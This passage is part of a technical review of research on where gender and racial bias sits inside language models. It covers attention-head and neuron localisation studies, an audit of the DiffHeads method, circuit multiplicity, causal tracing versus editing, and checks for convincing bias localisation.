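The studies disagree about where in the network the bias is. *Attention Speaks Volumes* (Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran, 2024) adds another location, the last third of the layers. The study gave four models questions such as who was uncomfortable using a phone, a grandson or his grandfather, and measured how much attention each layer gave to the two people just before the answer.

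| Study | Model | What the test measured | Components | Location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Whom a pronoun refers to | Heads | Middle (layers 4 and 5 of 12) |
| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Pronoun after a profession | Neurons | Bottom (embeddings and first layer) |
| Chintam and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Pronoun after a profession | Heads | Mostly the last four of 12 layers |
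| Yang and colleagues | BERT-base | Associations between words | Heads | All layers |
| Adiga and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2, Llama 3 | Choice between two people | Whole layers | Last third |
| D'Souza | GPT-2 Small | Activity for stereotypical words | Neurons | All layers |
| Gamboa and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Word that fills a gap | Neurons | Mostly the last two of 32 layers |

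Gamboa and colleagues cite the 2025 version of *Bias A-head?* as placing the most biased attention heads in the last layer, but the 2023 version reports them in every layer. Gamboa and colleagues also cite research that found bias neurons at both the top and the bottom of some models.

Differences between models can't be the main reason, because four of the seven rows concern GPT-2 small. The task seems to matter more. In Vig's test for heads, the prompt contains the pronoun, and the task is to determine whom it refers to. In Chintam's, the task is to predict the pronoun, so information about the profession must reach the last position in the sentence. Chintam and colleagues suggest that late heads carry it there, after earlier layers have added to the representation of the profession. Vig's neurons were at the profession itself, where changing the earliest representation affects everything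 that follows. All three results could be correct, because they may describe different steps.

The scoring method also makes some parts of a model more likely to be selected. Neurons in the last layers act almost directly on next-word probabilities, so a score based on those probabilities may pick out neurons that make "Women" more likely in any sentence. Adiga and colleagues ranked layers by their attention to the more probable answer, but an unbiased model must also attend to a person to name them. They had considered ranking layers by the difference in attention between the two people, which is closer to a measure of bias, but intervening on the layers selected this way reduced bias less.

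The researchers reduced attention to the favoured person in three layers, choosing the setting for each prompt that made the two answers as close to equally likely as possible. Bias scores improved by 0.28 on average across three benchmarks, and perplexity rose by 0.82%. Because the settings were chosen to equalise the probabilities, much of this improvement would be expected wherever attention influences the answer.

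Even within one model, the neurons linked to bias differ by language and by kind of bias. In Llama, the bias neurons for English were the most concentrated in the top layers, and those for Filipino were the least. English and Chinese shared 30.6% of their bias neurons, while Chinese and Filipino shared 12%. Neurons for disability bias were unusually common in early layers.

To separate the effect of the scoring method from that of the task, researchers could apply every method to the same model and sentences, then repeat the comparison with a second task. If the methods agreed within each task but identified different heads and neurons across tasks, the difference would be due to the task.

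### Hiding race and gender from a hiring model

The most practical success among these interventions did not depend on locating the bias in particular attention heads or neurons. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview applicants whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. The models showed little bias when given simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its website or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points despite the instruction. The differences consistently favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, in both open models and commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

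They could edit only the open models, which included Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 3 and Mistral 24B. For race and gender separately, and in each layer, they proceeded as follows:

1. They averaged the model's internal values over texts about each of two groups, for example Black and white people.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by its standard deviation. After rescaling to length 1, this gave a direction u that separates the groups.
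3. They calculated how far each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b.
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every internal value v to the midpoint: v′ = v + (b − v·u)u.

Suppose the averages for the two groups lie at 5 and 1 along u. The edit moves every applicant to the midpoint, 3, and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. Setting the value to zero instead would put applicants outside the normal range, and in early trials it left some models, such as Gemma 3, unable to give valid answers.

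After the edit, differences in interview rates were typically below one percentage point and always below 2.5. The average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma 2 and Mistral and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma 3 models. The directions came from artificial texts about many kinds of decisions but also worked on real résumés. Chintam's and Jahan's remedies did not transfer as well between tests.

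The edit also reduced bias when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Howard, a historically Black university, or Georgetown. This is good evidence that the models inferred race from the college and used it in their decisions, but it does not explain why they favoured Black applicants. The preference could come from the training text, the example answers or human ratings. The edit would work equally well in each case, and on a model that discriminated against Black applicants, because it removes the information about race on which any such bias depends.

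Reducing a bias by editing part of a model is weak evidence that the part caused the bias, and the same applies to editing facts. Chintam and colleagues cite research in which tracing where a model stores a fact did not predict where editing the fact would succeed. D'Souza located neurons that detect stereotypes but could not use them to reduce the bias.

Karvonen and Marks measured unequal treatment of equally qualified applicants, not bias amplification. They did not need to know how biased the training text was, because equal treatment is a sensible target in hiring. When a model invents patients, the target would be the real proportion of men and women with each disease, and the midpoint between male and female would match that only by chance.

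## Why finding biased components has not identified a cause

If a researcher scores every attention head in a model for bias and switches off the ten highest-scoring heads, a drop in biased answers does not by itself show that those heads caused the bias. In November 2026, S. M. Seefat Alam tested this kind of causal inference in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, an audit of the DiffHeads method.

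### How DiffHeads chooses heads

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, asked eight models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. On average, 51.8% of answers were unfair when the prompt demanded a direct answer, and 9.4% when it told the model to think step by step. Han and colleagues proposed that a few "bias heads" are active in direct answers and dormant in step-by-step ones. DiffHeads tries to find them:

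1. The model answers the same questions with both kinds of prompt.
2. A second language model labels each answer fair or unfair. A refusal to choose between the groups counts as fair.
3. Each head receives one score for the unfair answers and another for the fair ones. The score is the average of [max(0, o·v)]² over the answer's tokens, where o is what the head adds at a token and v is a reference direction computed from the answer. A high score means that the head pushed the model towards the answer it gave.
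4. The method selects heads that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones, and switches them off.

The results looked good. These are the shares of direct answers that the judge labelled unfair:

| Heads switched off | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.9% | 31.7% |
| Random heads | 68.1% | 27.7% |
| Heads chosen by DiffHeads | 28.5% | 10.8% |

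Llama's accuracy also fell, from 86.3% to 82.1% in mathematics and from 58.8% to 52.1% on a knowledge test. Han and colleagues consider this a minimal loss, but they did not check whether the answers to the bias questions still made sense. Their judge could only label answers fair or unfair, so even a garbled answer had to receive one of those labels.

One of their results also fits poorly with the idea of dormant heads. In a preliminary test on Qwen, switching off the suspected heads changed the unfairness rate by up to 18 points for direct answers and up to 60 for step-by-step answers, where these heads should have been mostly inactive.

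### What the head scores measured

Alam repeated the procedure on the same two models, using 60 questions to choose the heads and 80 others to test them. Qwen gave unfair answers 80% of the time when prompted to answer directly and 22.5% when prompted to reason first. Llama's figures were 78% and 17%.

Alam then tested whether answer length could explain the head scores. Unfair answers tend to be short, because choosing a group takes a few words while declining to choose usually takes a sentence or more. Alam scored every head again, this time comparing long answers with short ones regardless of fairness. Across all heads, the two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. The heads that seemed to favour unfair answers were largely the ones that favoured short answers. Four further checks supported this explanation.

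All of this evidence was correlational, because fairness and length had varied together. To separate them, Alam asked the 60 questions again with two new instructions, one asking for a choice followed by a detailed explanation and the other for a single short sentence. This produced long unfair answers and short fair ones, which had been rare. Alam kept the ten heads that DiffHeads had selected in Qwen and correlated their score with length and with the unfair label, separately for each prompt.

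| Prompt | Classifiable answers | Correlation with length | Correlation with "unfair" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 60 | −0.68 | +0.78 |
| Step by step | 40 | +0.22 | +0.62 |
| Long explanation | 60 | −0.28 | +0.39 |
| One short sentence | 60 | −0.03 | +0.69 |

(For the last figure, the audit gives 0.690 in one place and 0.725 in another.) If the heads responded to length, the correlation with length should have been strongly negative for every prompt, but it was for only one. Among the one-sentence answers, length explained 1% of the variance in the score. Alam had predicted the opposite result and rejected the length explanation.

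The correlation with length was still −0.758 when Alam pooled all 220 answers, because answers to different prompts differed in both length and score. The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variance, more than length and fairness did together (52%). After adjustment for the other variables, scores were high for the shortest answers (about 10 tokens) and the longest (about 384), but low for the explanations in between (about 165). The four prompts differed in wording, layout and the kind of answer they requested, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered.

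The correlations with "unfair" might seem to rescue DiffHeads, but a simpler property of the answers explains them equally well. An answer that chooses a group has to name it. A short refusal, such as a statement that gender does not determine leadership, often names neither group. The 60 one-sentence answers divided as follows:

| Label | Names a group | Names no group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfair | 47 | 0 |
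| Fair | 1 | 12 |

The labels "unfair" and "contains the name of a group" differ on only one of the 60 answers. Answer length and group names together explained 53.4% of the variance in the head score, and answer length and the fairness label explained 55.0%. The heads might promote prejudice, or they might help to write words such as "men" and "women". We cannot tell which from these data, so this is another case of non-identifiability. Alam measured the overlap between the labels only in one-sentence answers, and longer refusals have more room to mention both groups.

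### What happened when the heads were off

The description of DiffHeads does not fully specify how to compute the reference direction v, so Alam tried two versions. One takes v from the model's final layer and the other from the same layer as the head. Only two of ten selected heads were common to both versions.

| Model and source of v | Unfair before | Unfair after | Unclassifiable answers, out of 80 |
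| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, final layer | 76.2% | 77.5% | 0 |
| Qwen, same layer | 76.2% | 87.3% | 1 |
| Llama, same layer | 70.8% | 79.5% | 7 |
| Llama, final layer | 70.8% | 58.2% | 25 |

Only the last row shows a reduction, and Alam excluded it because the intervention made 31% of the answers unclassifiable. The 58.2% rate leaves out those 25 answers. Counting them as "not unfair" would have lowered the rate to 40% and made a damaged model look much fairer than the original. In an earlier test, switching off a random set of heads in Qwen changed 19 answers from unfair to fair, but 14 of them contained faults such as repeated words. The apparent improvement disappeared when Alam removed the faulty answers.

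Alam also switched off ten random sets of heads in each model, matched by layer to the selected ones. Among the sets that broke no more than a fifth of the answers, the share of unfair answers ranged from 0.641 to 1.000 in Qwen and from 0.603 to 0.886 in Llama. Comparing the selected heads with a single random set could therefore have made the selected heads look helpful or harmful by chance. Some random sets did reduce unfairness, so the negative result applies only to the heads that the method selects. Switching off a control set of heads had a clear effect, so the experiment was able to detect one.

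Changing the prompt reduced unfair answers far more than changing the attention heads did. The test prompts told the model to play a role that encouraged it to choose. On a set of 61 questions, removing the role reduced Qwen's rate of unfair answers from 96.7% to 18.0%.

The audit also has limits. It used 60 questions to choose the heads, compared with 2,516 in the original study, and tested only two fairly small models in a compressed format. A set of rules labelled the answers, and one annotator, Alam, agreed with 87% of the labels. DiffHeads might work with more questions or a different interpretation of its description, but its users would still have to show that the selected heads respond to unfairness and not to group names.

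### Several circuits can fit the same behaviour

A better score would not remove every ambiguity. A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces a certain behaviour on its own, and one network may contain many circuits for the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three neurons, the network was small enough to check every possible circuit.

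A neural network trained to compute XOR contained 85 circuits that each computed it perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations that matched its neurons' activity, since XOR can be expressed in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Most of the 45,543 interpretations were incompatible with one another. Larger networks had more interpretations, while training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

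Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest an explanation that predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it may be good enough even if it isn't unique. They also acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models.

Studies from 2026 have found the same problem in language models but differ on how much it matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits had different connections but appeared to do the same computation. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. If this is typical, different circuits for the same task may be samples of one mechanism.

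Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method used to analyse how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The analytic options, including how to switch components off and how to score the result, all came from published software, and 7,561 combinations of them produced circuits. From each circuit, Mahale drew a conclusion about its size and whether it was mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen analyses disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common conclusion placed the behaviour in the early layers (41% of analyses), and the next most common placed it in the late layers (28%).

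Part of this disagreement was only about circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only their layers, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the analyses detected something real, but not reliably. The circuits also behaved differently, which counts against the idea that they are samples of one mechanism. The two studies are compatible, since Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the input, while Mahale did the reverse. Both studies used simple tasks unrelated to bias.

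The component searches placed gender bias in different layers of GPT-2 small, and Mahale's result shows that a difference in method alone can produce such a disagreement.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested small groups of neurons in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The questions required two steps, such as naming a character related to the hero of *The Lion King*. When Yavuz copied in the values of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone, most models answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz also tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that a few neurons were usually enough to change the answer. The full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

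Many alternative sets of components were found more often when the model had been less sure of its answer (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between more and less sure after seeing some of the data. Many tests of bias involve close decisions, such as between "he" and "she", so they may also have many alternative sets.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual comparison with random neurons and still have nothing to do with the content of a question. Setting 12 neurons in a smaller model to zero reduced its preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so the model depended on them but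 did not seem to use them to identify the city. The bias neurons that Gamboa and colleagues set to zero could be of this kind, and the same replacement test would help to find out.

### The place to edit need not be the place of storage

A successful repair does not confirm a location, as a study of facts demonstrated. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching:

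1. The model reads a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. The researchers add random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle", which reduces the probability to 0.1%.
3. They restore the original values in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those layers carry information about the fact.

They then edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers it identifies. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success across all facts and layers, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Editing layer 6 worked well for almost any fact, including facts that tracing located in other layers.

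Tracing may still correctly locate the information in an ordinary run, but an edit has to be made where it can override that information, which need not be the same place. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task that closely resembled tracing. In that task, the tracing results helped predict whether an edit would succeed, but much less than the choice of layer did.

How well tracing identifies the best layers to edit seems to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in a text's words in stages instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers that tracing identified were also the best to edit (a correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked in many layers that tracing had not identified.

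Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence for bias in *BiasEdit*. They traced stereotypes in language models and found strong effects in MLP layers near both the bottom and the top. They then trained small helper networks to change the weights so that a model would give a stereotyped sentence and its opposite the same probability. Editing the top layers did less damage than editing the bottom ones, even though tracing had identified both. In Llama 3 8B, edits to the last two layers reduced the gender score on StereoSet from 72.3 to 49.2, where 50 is neutral. Even this edit did considerable damage, as the model's preference for meaningful sentences over meaningless ones fell by 13 points.

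A developer who wants a fairer model can still reasonably edit wherever it works best, whether or not the stereotype came from there.

### Other components can take over

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers switched off one attention layer while a model recalled a fact, another layer's effect increased and partly made up for the loss. Suppose head A normally adds 3 points to the score of "she" and head B adds nothing, but B adds 2 points when A is off. Switching off A lowers the score by only 1 point, so A seems to matter a third as much as it does. Switching off B alone has no effect, so a search that tests one head at a time would miss B.

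The compensation is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for single heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens. It found compensation for many heads in the later layers, but this did not fully replace what the ablated heads had contributed. Ablating a head therefore still gives some information about its importance.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) suggests a way to find backup components, which is to remove the main circuit first and then look for components that become important in its absence. On this view, a full explanation has to include these backups as well as the components that produce the behavior in an intact model.

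Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that many apparent backups do not react to the damage at all. They describe a component's response as

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the intervention, "own" is the part of the response that does not depend on it, and γ is a fixed number. A component may always oppose a certain signal, whether or not anyone intervenes. Suppose head A adds 4 points and head B always subtracts half of what A adds, for a total of 2. With A off, B has nothing to oppose, and the total is 0. The score has fallen by 2 points instead of 4, as if B had repaired half of the damage, but B has followed the same rule throughout.

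Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 components in four models judging factual statements, and 68 of them fitted this formula. If the formula also holds for bias, researchers could measure γ in the intact model and correct for it, which would be easier than searching for hidden backups. Nobody has yet tested this on stereotypes.

D'Souza barely changed GPT-2's bias by switching off neurons, perhaps because other components took over from them, or because those neurons never affected the bias. Switching off more components cannot show which explanation is right, because a large enough ablation will damage any behaviour. A better test would switch off the other candidate components too, then restore the neurons one group at a time and check whether the stereotype returns while general ability stays the same.

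### Removed bias can leave traces

An edit can remove the most obvious sign of a bias but leave enough information to reconstruct the bias. Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) showed this in word embeddings. Earlier work had tried to remove gender from embeddings, for instance by deleting the direction that separates "he" from "she". Afterwards, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and other words for jobs associated with women. A simple classifier could still identify which words had originally leaned male or female.

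Suppose that an embedding has one number for gender and another for care work, and that "nurse", "nanny" and "midwife" score high on both. Setting the gender number to zero leaves their care-work scores high. Any model that has learned to associate care work with women can use those scores in place of the gender number.

The same could happen in a language model, where later layers can reconstruct what an edit removed from an earlier one. However, a classifier may also extract information that the model never uses, so recoverable information may indicate that the bias remains but does not prove it. Karvonen and Marks reduced this risk by editing every layer and measuring the hiring decisions themselves.

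Xu and colleagues tested whether their edits carried over to synonyms of the words in the benchmark. Across 12 combinations of four models and three kinds of bias, the stereotype score moved closer to neutral in eight, stayed the same in one and moved further away in three. In Mistral-7B, the edit raised the gender score from 48.2, which was close to neutral, to 58.2. Edits could also have side effects on other groups. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) states in its title that reducing one bias can make others worse.

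### Internal scores and biased decisions

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021), tested whether bias in word embeddings predicts bias in the systems that use them. They trained many systems to detect hate speech or to work out whom a pronoun refers to, using embeddings with different amounts of measured bias. They found no reliable correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in the systems. Reducing the measured bias of the embeddings may therefore leave a system's decisions unchanged.

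This work predates current language models, and later research gives some reason for optimism. In the studies by Bai, Jia and their colleagues, stronger word associations predicted more discriminatory choices, but those associations were measured in the models' output, not inside the network. The problem persists where researchers have compared an internal score with behaviour. In Alam's audit, the head score correlated positively with unfair answers for all four prompts, yet switching off the heads did not make the answers fairer.

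The wording of a benchmark can change the result. The unedited Llama 3 8B had a gender score of 72.3 on the original StereoSet sentences and 45.4 on Xu's version with synonyms. The first score suggests a strong stereotype, and the second suggests a slight preference for its opposite. A component that explains the first score might have little effect on the second, and neither score measures how the model would treat a job applicant.

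### Checks for a convincing localisation

These problems suggest checks for any claim to have found the components that cause a bias. The table applies them to Jahan's pilot study of July 2026, which deleted part of the output of selected attention heads in BERT, GPT-2 and two smaller models. The study is a good test case because its method is precise and reduced the measured bias in all four models.

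| Check | Jahan's study |
| --- | --- |
| Does the score respond to bias and not to a property that accompanies it? | Not established. The ranking favours any head that affects the prediction of pronouns. |
| Did the researchers choose and test the components on different data? | No. WinoBias served both purposes. |
| Did the chosen components do better than ten or more random sets from the same layers? | Not tested. The study compared three similar rankings but no random heads. |
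| Does replacing a component's values with those from comparable prompts have the expected effect? | Not tested. The method deletes part of the output. |
| Did the model still work properly on the sentences used to measure bias? | Unknown. The study measured language ability on Wikipedia text. |
| Did the researchers look for backups after the intervention? | No. |
| Can a newly trained classifier still recover the bias? | Not tested. |
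| Did other measures and real decisions improve? | StereoSet scores moved in both directions, and the study did not test decisions. |
| Do the components explain why the bias exceeds a stated baseline? | Not tested. The target was equal probabilities for "he" and "she". |

Whether the models worked properly on the test sentences matters here, even though they wrote no text that could be garbled. Jahan measured the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she". If a model gives "he" 30% and "she" 10%, the gap is 20 percentage points. If damage to the model reduces these to 3% and 1%, the gap shrinks to 2 points, although "he" is still three times as likely. Reporting the ratio as well would reveal this.

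Jahan describes the heads as candidate locations for further inspection and does not claim to have found a cause. Several of the missing checks would be easy to run. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, so testing ten random sets of 20 would take little computing time, and the WinoBias sentences could be split into one part for choosing heads and another for testing them.

Checking against a baseline would require new models, like the retrained versions of OLMo that could test the sarcoidosis result. Researchers could continue training two copies of GPT-2 on texts that differ only in the share of nurses who are women. If the selected heads are responsible for amplification, copying their values from one model to the other should change how far the share of women among nurses in the output exceeds the share in the training text. Copying the values of other heads from the same layers should not.
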